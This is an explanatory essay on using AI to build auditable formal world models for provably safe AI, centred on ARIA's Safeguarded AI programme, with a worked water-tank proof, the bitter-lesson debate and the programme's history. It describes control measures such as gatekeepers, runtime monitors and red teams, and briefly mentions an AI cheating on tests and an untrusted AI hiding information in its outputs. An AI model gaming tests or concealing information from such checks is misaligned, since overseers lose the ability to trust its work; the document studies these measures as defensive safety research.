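# Using large-scale AI to build formal models that people can audit

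## What is the proposal, and which objection does it answer?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a system will behave. Engineers already apply it to some aircraft controllers and to small, critical pieces of software. Since about 2023, some AI researchers have proposed extending it to advanced AI, with AI systems doing most of the work. An AI system would write a mathematical description of the part of the world where another AI will act. AI would also search for a proof that the second system's actions stay within agreed limits there. People would inspect the description and the limits, and a small program would check the proof.

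Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of approaches and set out its usual three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model predicts what follows from a state of the world and an action. A specification states formally which behaviours are acceptable. A verifier produces a guarantee that the AI system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The researchers begin their case with the limits of testing, noting that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. If testers find no failure, the system may be safe or they may have looked in the wrong places, and they can't tell which from the results. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59m behind *Safeguarded AI*, a programme along these lines.

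### A tank, a valve and a proof

Take a water tank that holds 10 units. At each time step between 0 and 2 units flow in. If the level at the start of a step is 8 or more, a valve opens and drains 2 units during that step. Levels and flows are whole numbers. With L for the level and u for the inflow, the whole system comes to two rules:

- if L is 7 or less, the next level is L + u;
- if L is 8 or more, the next level is L + u − 2, where u is always 0, 1 or 2.

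These rules are a formal model, which is a world model written in a language with exact meaning so that a machine can check claims about it. They give a range for the inflow, not a forecast. The specification is that the level never exceeds 9, which leaves one unit to spare.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the level is now 9 or less. If it is 7 or below, an inflow of at most 2 brings it to 9 at most. If it is 8 or 9, the valve is open and drains 2, so an inflow of at most 2 cannot raise it. A tank that starts at 9 or below therefore stays there, whatever the sequence of inflows. There are 3^20 possible sequences, about 3.5 billion, over just 20 steps, but the proof covers sequences of any length by checking 30 cases, one for each combination of ten starting levels and three inflows.

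A well-chosen boundary makes this possible. The number 9, together with the claim that no single step leads from below the boundary to above it, is a certificate. A certificate is a mathematical object that shows that a system meets its specification, and it is easier to check than to find. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of the ARIA programme, lists induction proofs among the useful kinds, along with "barrier certificates", which generalise the boundary idea to systems that change continuously. Somebody still has to find the boundary. A limit of 8 fails, for instance, because a tank at 7 can go straight to 9. A few seconds of trial and error are enough for the tank, but the search may be very long for a power grid controlled by a neural network.

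The program that runs through the 30 cases is the trusted checker. It is the only part of the proof machinery that anyone has to trust, and it can be small even when the proofs are large. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a general-purpose checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. It does not matter who or what proposed the certificate, because a false one fails the check. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro base much of their argument in *Provably safe systems* (2023) on this point. They argue that a machine cannot prove a mathematical falsehood however intelligent it is, so people can use proofs from an AI whose aims they do not trust.

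### What the proof leaves out

Suppose a storm brings an inflow of 3 units per step. The old certificate still passes, because the checker tests it only against the model, which has not changed. But the real tank, at level 7 with its valve shut, rises to 10. In the next step the valve drains 2 units while 3 more come in, so the level reaches 11 and the tank overflows.

The error is at least where a person can find it. An engineer who has never read a proof can look at the line that limits u to 2, ask where the 2 came from, and change it to 3. The checker then rejects the certificate at level 7. No other limit on the water level would work, because from level 8 upwards the water can now gain a unit at every step. The tank needs a different valve. A valve that drains 3 would be enough, since the level could then never exceed 10, which the tank can just hold. A model is auditable when people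 can find, question and change the assumptions behind a result in this way.

A neural network trained on years of readings from the same tank might predict the next level very well, perhaps better than the two rules if the real valve sticks or leaks. But it is an opaque model, meaning a world model held in a network's weights with no readable statement of its rules. If the readings include no storm, the network's accuracy depends on calm weather, as the proof did, but the engineer has no written assumption to question. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and causal models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3.

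Zac Hatfield-Dodds thinks the storm problem defeats most or all of the approach. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says of the three-part scheme that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone must now show that the world model matches the world. He would rather spend that effort working out the threats directly. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares the scheme with the simulations that structural engineers run on buildings and bridges. Those simulations give quantitative estimates, while advocates of guaranteed safety hope for something much stronger.

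Nora Ammann, later the director of the ARIA programme, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model need not be exact so long as it errs on the safe side. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, allows everything the world can do, and possibly more. A tank model with inflows of 0 to 3 is sound for any weather up to the storm, although most days bring less. This is a real answer, but the range must also be narrow enough to prove a workable design safe. A model with inflows of 0 to 100 is sound for every storm there will ever be, but no valve that anyone could fit would be provably safe under it. One critic in the discussion under Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that striking this balance is feasible for the systems at issue.

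Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to quantify the gap. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in the world, over n steps, with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the chance of a storm is one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. The true probability may be higher, since a single step of storm will not flood the tank, but the guarantee weakens fast unless ε is tiny. ε must also be estimated from weather records and judgement, because it cannot be proved.

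They also recommend monitoring the system while it runs. A monitor on the inlet would register an inflow of 3 at the first step of the storm, when the tank is full but has not yet spilled, and a backup control could then shut the inlet. This seems to us the most practical defence, though it works only if the monitor detects the breach in time and the system has a safe state to switch to.

### The bitter lesson as an objection

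The guarantee therefore depends on the model, which somebody has to write. The tank's model took two lines. Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers, and scientists have for epidemics and particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues consider writing a model by hand the best way to understand its assumptions, but they concede that this may not be possible where an AI system deals directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem. Ammann likewise grants that the systems whose verified properties people rely on today take a great deal of labour to build and are simpler than the ones she has in mind.

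In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on 70 years of AI research, Richard Sutton (2019) gives a well-known reason to expect that more labour will not help. He claims that general methods that exploit computation eventually beat the alternatives by a wide margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to work as if the supply of computation were fixed, in which case human knowledge of the domain is one of the few things that can improve a system. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. The two methods that seem to scale without limit are search, which tries out possibilities, and learning, which extracts patterns from data or experience.

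Sutton takes his examples from across the field. In 1997 a program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Some 20 years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded at Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. In each case, Sutton argues, researchers built in what they knew, which helped in the short term and pleased them. Later the gains leveled off, the built-in knowledge even got in the way, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning.

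A hand-written world model looks like another case of building in what people know. The objection to safety proofs is therefore that such models will be too crude and take too long to build. They will be crude because they omit whatever their writers failed to think of, as the tank model omitted storms. They will take too long because a team of experts needs years to model one domain, and AI systems built with little expert knowledge will keep improving in the meantime. Ammann reports that people often take the lesson to mean that symbolic approaches in general are doomed.

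### The reply

The reply is to accept most of this objection but have AI write the models. Dalrymple had sketched the idea in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, where AI services generate the models and the human work shrinks to "something more like code review". By 2024 he and his colleagues could point to language models that write probabilistic programs, which describe uncertain processes and can serve as world models. They expected this approach to scale because the AI does most of the work, and the results to be fairly readable because language models learn from code that people wrote. They named predictive accuracy as one of the main difficulties.

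Ammann proposes that narrow AI systems help human experts write formal models, and she hopes to keep the finished models fully open to human audit. She explicitly addresses the objection from the bitter lesson. She reads the lesson as evidence against hard-coded heuristics and for methods that scale well with parallel computation, such as learning and search, which are the methods an AI uses when it helps write formal models. She does not want to automate the writing fully, because a model written by an AI working alone could carry that AI's mistakes or misaligned aims into every proof that relies on it.

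*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, describes the same division of labour for proofs. AI does the hard work of searching for proofs, while the checker stays small. People then have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them, and human reviewers should study those.

Dalrymple and colleagues give two reasons to think that a good formal model can be found. First, they argue that an AI able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That is fair, but the accurate model could be an opaque one inside the AI. They accept that models of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy against readability, and they suggest representing people's behaviour as a range of possibilities, much as the tank model does with its inflow. Their second reason, a comparison with chess, is more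 encouraging. The rules of chess are far simpler than any strategy for playing it well, so a readable model of an AI's surroundings might be much easier to get than a readable account of the AI itself. They say that whether this holds outside games is an empirical question for each domain.

### Where the computation goes

"Use more computation" can mean quite different things here, and the differences matter for whether the reply works.

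Developers can use computing power to train a larger, opaque network on more data, which is the approach Sutton's history most obviously favours. Predictions may improve a great deal, but reviewers will still have nothing to read.

An AI system, the builder, can use large amounts of computation to write a formal model. It might draft many candidate programs, compare each with recorded data, and revise or discard the ones that fit badly. Given a log from the tank, it could try valves that open at 6, 7, 8 or 9 and keep the version that reproduces the readings. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a statistical variant in which the machine samples many possible theories according to how plausible they are given the data, and the approximation improves with more samples or a larger network. The final tank model can still be two lines long, however long the search runs. A model of a national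 economy might be much longer, and people can't usefully audit a formal model that nobody has time to read.

They can instead use the computation to search for proofs. More computation can then produce certificates for systems that no human team could verify by hand, without enlarging the checker. But it doesn't make the model more accurate. A thousand times more proof search on the tank would have found the same valid certificate, and the storm would still have flooded the floor. A team that wrote its world model by hand and automated only the proofs would therefore not answer the objection from the bitter lesson, which is about how the model is built.

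## Does building formal models by machine satisfy the bitter lesson?

Parts of Sutton's essay support the view that formal modelling satisfies the bitter lesson if a machine writes the world model as well as the proofs, but other parts count against any plan in which people have to understand the result.

### Where the essay favours machine-built models

In the last paragraph, Sutton advises researchers to stop building in their own ideas about space, objects, other agents and symmetries, and to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover such things. He expects these methods to find good approximations, but "the search for them should be by our methods ...". He wants agents to make discoveries themselves instead of being given ones that people have already made.

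A builder that reads a log of tank levels and finds the valve's threshold by trial and error fits this description well. No engineer told it about the valve, and it could also model a pump or a heating system without anyone redesigning it.

Learning can also come before the formal model. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automatic method that analyzes a trained neural network and writes Python code for the algorithm the network has learned. In his example, the network had learned to add. His group then used Dafny, a language for verified programs, to prove the code correct for all numbers, including those the network never saw in training. Tegmark calls this a toy example, and addition has a short, exact rule that the method could extract.

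People design the formal language, but a general-purpose one contains no facts about tanks. Python provides variables, arithmetic and conditions, which a builder can use to describe a tank correctly or incorrectly. Sutton accepts about this much built-in structure in vision networks. He notes that modern ones still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, and he counts their success as a victory for computation. A modelling language with built-in solid bodies or rational agents would be harder to defend, because Sutton lists objects and agents among the things to leave out. The ARIA programme is developing its own mathematical language for models, so it also has to decide how much structure to build in.

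Two of Sutton's examples also relied on formal models, though he doesn't mention this. The program that beat Kasparov in 1997 searched ahead using the exact rules of chess, which programmers had written by hand. Those rules are a complete world model for the game. Computation replaced human strategy but not the rules, and the same was true of Go. In speech and vision, nobody had such rules to write down, and learned statistical models came to do the whole task. This history therefore supports different expectations for a power grid, depending on whether a grid is more like chess or speech.

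### Where it counts against them

Sutton calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He describes the outside world as "arbitrary, intrinsically-complex" and says its complexity is endless. Anyone who builds a readable model is betting that it needs to capture only a small part of this complexity.

More computation could make that bet worse. Suppose a builder's models of a grid predict better as they grow from 200 lines to 2,000 to two million. An opaque network can grow large enough to get all of that gain, but a model that people must audit has to stop growing at roughly the point where the reviewers give up. Its accuracy would then level off, repeating the pattern Sutton describes. Still, Sutton asks only for good approximations, and a safety proof may need less accuracy than a forecast does.

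People also write the specification. This seems a smaller problem, because a reinforcement learner, the kind of system Sutton favours, also needs a goal. A limit on a tank's water level expresses what people want without giving the builder any information about how tanks behave. The limit does assume that the level is worth tracking, which is uncontroversial for a tank. But the choice of quantities to track in an ecosystem may encode much of what experts know, in which case the specification would reintroduce human knowledge.

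Sutton grants that relying on human knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, but says that in practice time spent on one is not spent on the other, and researchers become attached to their approach. A team that keeps adding modelling templates for each new industry would be an example of this problem, even if a machine fills them in. One could also argue that the lesson is about task performance rather than assurance, and so does not apply to safety proofs.

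### Language models complicate both sides

The builder is usually a language model, and language models learn mainly from text that people wrote. Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that language models clearly use massive computation but also build in a great deal of human knowledge. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. They scaled enormously by absorbing the internet, but the internet is finite, and he thinks their reliance on it will eventually hold them back. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported in May that he considers them a "dead end" for superintelligence.

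These remarks weaken both the usual form of the objection and the reply to it. If a large language model owes much of its ability to human knowledge, its success is not clean evidence that systems should do without such knowledge. But a language model that writes a good model of a tank may be drawing partly on textbook examples, and so on what people have already discovered, as well as on search. Sutton told Patel that starting from human knowledge and then adding methods that scale need not go badly in principle, but in practice always has.

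How much a formal model depends on human knowledge probably varies by domain. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) argues that models can't avoid this dependence when human knowledge is a large part of what they represent. She thinks Sutton's comparison with games, where information is freely available, is a poor guide for language research. Sensors can supply most of the facts about a water tank, but not a definition of harm to a patient.

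Sutton's main complaint about language models is in fact one that the reply can partly meet. He says they predict what a person would say and not what will happen, and that nothing in their normal use tells them whether they were right. He contrasts this with modelling the world, where one makes a prediction and then sees the outcome. A builder that has to reproduce recorded readings faces that kind of correction. The language model supplies guesses, and the data decide which of them survive. (He doesn't extend the complaint to mathematics. Looking for a proof, he told Patel, is more like planning, whereas the empirical world has to be learned.)

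He also doesn't object to world models as such. The abstract of his talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025) calls for world models, planning and high-level knowledge, with the agent continually creating its own abstractions. Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab with him, told Sequoia Capital that agents should learn from simulators, "but simulators they make themselves", which is close to the proposal in the reply.

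Javed's reason is that an agent that has learned its own model can correct it from experience, while a simulator built by engineers improves only when the engineers notice a mistake. An audited formal model has some of the same weakness. A machine can propose a correction at once, but people still have to review it, and the checker has to recheck the proofs, some of which may then fail, as the tank's did. Patel later restated Sutton's view as a preference for techniques that use computation effectively and scalably, and pointed out that language models learn nothing during deployment, where they use most of their computation. A formal model that nobody may change between audits also learns nothing during deployment.

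### Short theories and long lists

Sutton and Javed also defend the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is massively more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. Every approximation of the world is therefore severe and has to change as the agent moves through it. Sutton calls any simulation "microscopic" compared with the real world. If he is right, a formal model of a national grid looks hopeless.

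David Dalrymple, former director of the ARIA programme, in effect answered this question in a 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He starts from Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. For hundreds of years, he says, the right scientific theories have turned out to have a fairly low description length, meaning that they can be stated briefly. Such theories are hard to find, but once found they hold up even in situations that nobody has tried before. New physics may still be discovered, but physicists have already explored energies and distances many orders of magnitude beyond anything that affects infrastructure. Dalrymple therefore thinks that science already has more or less the right models for power grids, supply chains, aerospace and drug manufacturing, although not all of them are in a form that computers can use.

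He does not expect engineering designs to be that short. A graphics processor, for example, has billions of components. He thinks the best solutions to large problems, and the proofs that they work, will be too complex for anyone to understand. Only the proofs' assumptions have to be readable. On this view, developers can use as much computation as they like on designs and proofs, while people read the science.

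The argument is persuasive for the laws of nature but much less so for the systems they govern. The relation between voltage and current in a wire can be written in one line. A model of a grid must also list the wires, the transformers and the settings of every protective relay, and a principle of simplicity can't shorten that list. Under Dalrymple's own distinction, the list counts as engineering. The grid operator may have it in a database, but checking that the database matches the equipment is different work from auditing a theory.

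Even the science is short only by comparison. Dalrymple imagines many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists auditing it with AI's help, and he calls the assumptions "barely comprehensible" to the scientific community as a whole. A regulator with a small staff could not check them alone.

### Bounds instead of forecasts

Dalrymple's other answer is that a model used for proofs is "not a simulator". He wants a model that could support a proof that, in his hypothetical example, the probability of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. He doesn't ask it to predict the weather 15 years ahead, which nobody can do.

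Bounds of this kind are easy to calculate for the tank, without a weather forecast or a simulation. Suppose that each step has at most a one in a thousand chance of bringing a storm inflow of 3 units, independently of the other steps, and that the tank starts at 9 or below. A single storm step can raise the level to 10 but no higher, and ordinary steps then keep it at 10 or below, so the tank can overflow only if at least two storm steps occur. A run of 100 steps contains 4,950 pairs of steps, and the chance that both steps in a given pair are stormy is at most one in a million, so the probability of an overflow is below 0.5%. The cruder formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, which counts any storm step as a possible failure, gives a bound of about 10%.

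The better figure assumes that storm steps occur independently, but real storms can last for more than one step. If storm steps nearly always came in pairs, the true risk could be close to 5%, ten times as high. The bound also gets weaker as the number of steps grows. Over 1,000 steps there are 499,500 pairs, and the same reasoning shows only that the risk is below about 50%.

For large systems, Dalrymple would combine many small arguments by "assume-guarantee" reasoning. Engineers prove a guarantee about each part, assuming that the guarantees about its neighbours hold, and then check that the guarantees fit together. For instance, the owner of the supply pipe might prove that the pipe never delivers more than 2 units per step, and the tank's proof could then assume that limit. In physical systems, the guarantee can concern energy. If the total energy is limited, engineers can sometimes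 show, without tracking individual fluctuations, that a large one is extremely improbable.

### When a bound is tight enough to use

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a case where bounds do seem to be enough. In a design called black-box simplex, an advanced controller runs a system, with a simpler, more conservative controller as backup. The model only has to show which states the system could reach over the next couple of steps. The backup takes over if it couldn't recover from any one of those states. The advanced controller may be a neural network that nobody can inspect. For a heating system, a guaranteed upper limit on the temperature two steps from now would be enough, even if the exact temperature is unknown.

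She uses the design to answer a criticism from Andrew Dickson, who expects guarantees to hold for short periods at best. Short periods are enough for this design if a safe state exists and the backup can reach it. A heating system has such a state because it can switch itself off, but nobody can switch off a virus after its release.

Ammann's method of bounding has difficulty with viruses. Dickson claims that predicting whether a virus is dangerous would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Ammann replies that a guarantee needs far less. It would require modelling every protein that the virus codes for with every protein on the outer membrane of human cells, each pair within a patch of membrane about 100 nanometres in radius. If no viral protein can help the virus enter a cell, the virus cannot infect a person.

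This bound is too loose to use alone. Ammann notes that it would rule out some helpful gene therapies, and that screening for the ability to bind to human cells would catch many useful drugs. She therefore adds a stage in which scientists develop antibodies against each flagged protein, and laboratories refuse to make a sequence only if no antibody works against its protein. But safety then depends on antibody stocks and outbreak monitoring as well as on the proof, and she accepts that the whole scheme is beyond current capabilities.

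The bound may not be sound either. Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He says that biologists cannot yet identify about 40% of the RNA in people, and that proving synthetic DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". If the list of membrane proteins has gaps, or the model of how they interact is wrong, a dangerous virus could pass. Dalrymple now prefers an easier target. He told The Cognitive Revolution that one might verify that a robotic factory makes only protective masks, rather than that a genetic sequence is not a virus.

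### What the critics and defenders still dispute

Part of the dispute is about how much the advocates promise. Dickson thinks they promise failure rates of 0% for complex systems in the physical world. Agustin Martinez Suñe calls this unfair, because the specification may allow some probability of harm and the aim is a quantifiable bound. Ammann distinguishes several kinds of proof. One might establish that two subsystems never run at the same time, or that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. A weaker kind shows only that an estimate would become correct if the computation ran for long enough. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that monitoring a system at runtime would be pointless "if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection is unconvincing because the monitor is there to catch errors in the model.

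Human behaviour is a more serious difficulty. In another comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Allowing a range of possible behaviour, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest, works for a crowd leaving a stadium if one can bound how fast people walk. In a conversation, the only range certain to be sound includes nearly everything a person might do, so no message can be proved harmless. Ammann largely concedes this, and does not think the approach suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

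The same commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would remain if AI did only tasks that people can formally verify. Dalrymple has since guessed, without giving a derivation, that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks whose specification could have a single correct answer. He wants a single answer so that an untrusted AI can't hide anything in its choice between solutions. Requiring a single answer is stricter than requiring a safety bound, so the share of work that bounds could cover may be larger.

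Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and he expects that someone will still have to deal with the risks of the opaque systems that do them. This is a weaker form of the bitter lesson, and it is hard to dispute for speech or conversation. Ammann replies that each application may be narrow while the process that produces them is general, so separate models could together cover a wide range of tasks. That would answer much of the objection, but only if the process is general.

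### Four tests

Argument alone will not settle the matter. The evidence has to answer four questions.

1. Do the models improve with more computation and stronger builders, without new human design for each domain? The builder's method should stay fixed as it moves from tanks to grids to factories. If engineers have to supply a new vocabulary or a new set of templates each time, they are still doing the work that Sutton expects computation to overtake.

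2. Do passed checks track truth? A search finds whatever passes its acceptance test, the check that a generated model must pass before anyone uses it. Commonly this means agreement with recorded data. If the tank's log never shows a level above 6, a valve that opens at 7, 8 or 9 fits it equally well, and no amount of further search will tell the builder which is right.

3. Does the method reach noisy and physical systems? The tank has whole-number levels, perfect readings and nothing hidden. Real valves stick and real sensors drift. Speech and vision, where learned statistical models beat explicit rules, were noisy too, so success in games with exact rules would be weak evidence about a power station.

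4. Does human review stay manageable as the output grows? An engineer can question every line of a two-line model. If a better model of a grid needs a hundred times as many assumptions, reviewers need a way to find the few that matter for safety, or a hundred times as many hours.

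## What did the Safeguarded AI programme plan, and what has it produced?

ARIA set out to show the whole approach working on a real system. In the programme's first thesis, from February 2024, Dalrymple aimed to demonstrate it in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or running clinical trials. AI would help experts write the formal model. The finished system would have to beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, and its full deployment would have to be worth billions of pounds. Such a demonstration would have provided evidence on all four tests.

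ARIA has since cancelled the machine-learning part of this plan, and then the main phase of physical applications. The programme now focuses on mathematical tools and cybersecurity. It has funded theory, early software and some pilots, but has not yet reported an AI-written formal model that guarantees the safety of a physical system.

### The gatekeeper

ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) introduced the central idea as a "gatekeeper", an AI that keeps other AI systems within agreed limits. In Dalrymple's thesis, the gatekeeper is closer to a multi-stage process involving several AI systems and several groups of people. If a company wanted a neural network to control the valve on the water tank, the work would go roughly as follows.

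1. Several copies of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of the day, each receive extra training for one task. One interviews engineers, one reads scientific papers and one analyses measurements. Each proposes changes to a shared formal model of the tank. If the rainfall records contain a storm, for example, the last might propose raising the maximum inflow from 2 units to 3. Another copy discusses risks and benefits with the people affected and proposes changes to the specification. All the proposals go into a version control system, the kind of software that programmers use to track changes, and people review every one.

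2. Developers turn a further copy into the controller, using a form of reinforcement learning that favours networks whose behaviour is easy to verify. When a proof fails, the verifier may be able to return the case that broke it, such as a level of 7 with an inflow of 3. Training can then concentrate on cases like that.

3. Another copy searches for a certificate that the controller meets the specification, and the trusted checker examines it.

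4. If the certificate passes, representatives of the people affected decide whether to deploy the controller. While it runs, a monitor compares the sensor readings with the model.

The certificate would cover every starting condition the model allows, whereas ordinary testing samples only some cases. It would show that, for each condition C in a possibly infinite family, the probability that the system becomes unsafe, given C, is at most p%. The tank's original proof was a simple case in which p was zero and the family contained every starting level from 0 to 9.

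The thesis allows AI systems that search for proofs or become the controller to be far more capable than people, but keeps those that help write the model at roughly human level. This is probably because the checker can catch false proofs but leaves people to catch any false assumptions. The limit weakens the programme as a reply to the bitter lesson, because ARIA could have run more of these model-writing systems, or run them for longer, but could not have switched to much better ones as AI improved.

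Dalrymple also gives a sample specification. It compares two runs of the world model under the same random events, one with the AI in control and one in which the AI does nothing. The chance that somebody comes to harm in the first run but not in the second must be below one in 10,000. Suppose that an idle controller would let the water tank flood a neighbour's house in 1% of runs. An AI controller prevents all of those floods but, in one run out of 5,000, causes a flood that would not otherwise have happened. It has cut the risk of flooding fiftyfold but still fails, because the specification does not offset the harm it causes against the harm it prevents. The workflow leaves the people who live near the tank to decide whether this is the right rule.

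### A language for many kinds of model

Dalrymple wants the language for the shared model to be a "meta-ontology" rather than an ontology, and quotes Sutton's advice to build in only meta-methods. An ontology lists the kinds of thing in the world, such as tanks, valves and pipes, and their possible relationships. A meta-ontology is a framework in which people and AI systems can write many such lists. Ordinary differential equations, an existing example, can describe continuous change in a water level or a population.

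ARIA's language would have to combine many frameworks of this kind. The water level in a real tank, for example, can be any number between 0 and 10, so the language must allow infinitely many states. Dalrymple requires only that the space of states be "σ-compact", meaning that a countable collection of compact pieces covers it. The real number line qualifies, since the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2 and so on together cover it.

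The language also has to express both kinds of uncertainty in the tank example: probabilities, as for a storm, and ranges without probabilities, as for the ordinary inflow. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Someone who knows only that the chance of a storm is between one in 2,000 and one in 500 needs to combine the two by giving a range of probabilities, and a proof should then hold for every value in that range.

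Models written by different teams must also fit together. Dalrymple's examples are a lockdown that changes the demand for electricity and a vaccine project that changes the course of an epidemic.

Ammann kept these aims in her revised thesis of 2026. She is betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures combine, because circuits, program syntax and many existing modelling languages are all diagrams of objects linked by rules. In her most ambitious description of the project, she compares it to the relational model, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which became the basis for the database language SQL.

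This design leaves the builder to describe what the world contains, as Sutton would want. But mathematicians are still designing the framework, and nobody yet knows whether AI builders will do better with it than with an ordinary programming language. Language models have learned from enormous amounts of Python, but they will have almost nothing written in ARIA's language to learn from when it first appears.

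An explicit model may also be very hard to solve. The equations of fluid flow take a few lines, but solving them for a particular pipe can require a huge amount of computation. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that neural networks could help without the proof having to assume they are right. A network proposes a solution, and the proof shows how far it departs from what the equation requires. This seems a good use of opaque systems, although the proof also has to establish a limit on how fast small errors grow. In a turbulent flow, a solution that nearly satisfies the equation at each moment can still end up far from the true one.

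### Why ARIA cancelled the machine-learning phase

In the first thesis, training builders and provers was a separate technical area. Specialised versions of frontier models would learn ARIA's language, extract figures from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, and turn scientific papers into formal models. The most ambitious versions would conjecture models from data alone. ARIA planned to award £18m to a single non-profit organisation for this work, and first offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals. Dalrymple wanted strict security for the work because he thought success would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. The mathematical tools, however, were to be open source.

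ARIA never made the £18m award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from 28 November, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. So had measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, exceeded his expectations. He now thought that general models would soon acquire many of the skills the programme needed, so a dedicated team would add much less than he had believed. With applications about to close, he told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably select nobody. The technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

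ARIA moved the £18m to the tools and widened their purpose. Dalrymple had originally aimed them at the control of physical systems, but now he wanted a general toolkit that could also verify software and hardware, and make groups of AI agents easier to audit. He hoped AI companies would use it to train their next models. He argued that an AI that only has to make its code pass some tests can learn to cheat on them, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

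### From power grids to cybersecurity

Early in 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of physical applications but let the first-phase projects run to their planned end. It had wanted these applications to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general chat service. This plan relied partly on the hope that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available, and ARIA concluded that the speed of AI progress had proved that hope wrong.

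The programme had also lost its larger political aim, an agreement among rival AI developers to use advanced AI only with quantitative safety guarantees. In the first thesis, Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to argue that rivals might make such an agreement. It could hold if the risky period lasted less than 15 years and the restricted systems still delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he no longer thinks this is feasible, mainly because China is trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, which makes it harder to persuade each side that the other will wait. He also thinks the tools would have needed to be ready by now. In 2022 he had estimated the work would take five to ten years, which some people considered wildly optimistic.

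Dalrymple stepped down as director in 2026 and became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over. In her thesis, published in May, she agrees that international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She aims instead to make society more resilient, starting with software security. She still plans to work on power grids, transport and medical devices later, as the tools mature.

She also suggests that for scientific models in fields such as climate science and macroeconomics, where the causes are uncertain, verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. A consistent model of an economy has parts that don't contradict one another, but its predictions could still be badly wrong. Consistency is therefore a much weaker guarantee than the probability bounds Dalrymple had wanted for the programme's first applications.

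In SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, Ammann argues that in cybersecurity, AI now helps attackers and defenders find flaws about equally well, but defenders also have to install each repair, which takes time. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws at once. Between 2012 and 2017, DARPA, the US defence research agency, built verified flight-control software that expert attackers could not break, including software for a manned helicopter. ARIA's question is whether AI can make such work affordable. Ammann cautions that getting the specifications and assumptions right for real systems remains hard.

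ARIA offered £20m for this work and eventually committed £22m to eight projects, over a third of the programme's £59m budget. The targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of the call, *ARIA*, listed awards of £2.5m to £3.5m for each "blue team", which builds and verifies a component, and £2m to £3m for a "red team", which attacks it. ARIA opened a further, rolling call for blue teams on 4 September 2026.

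The projects run in eight-week sprints, and the red team tests the verified systems as the work proceeds. These tests help show whether claims that pass the checks are true. If attackers break a component that has a valid proof, either the specification was incomplete or one of the assumptions was false. By late November 2026, ARIA had announced the aims of the eight projects but not their findings.

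### What exists so far

The largest body of work is theoretical. ARIA funded 22 projects to define the language of models, specifications and proofs. Universities in Britain and abroad, small companies and independent researchers run the projects. An undated list marks seven as closed and 15 as active. Together, the projects are meant to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the language.

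One of the projects, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham, concerns "supermartingale certificates", which extend the idea of the tank's boundary to systems governed by chance. The simplest kind gives every state a danger score that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and, from any state, does not rise on average over the next step. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting score. For example, if a tank's level rises or falls by 1 unit with equal probability at each step, and the tank shuts down for good if it empties, then the level divided by 10 is a valid score. A tank that starts at 2 therefore has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 10. As with the boundary at 9, the checker only has to check one step ahead from each state.

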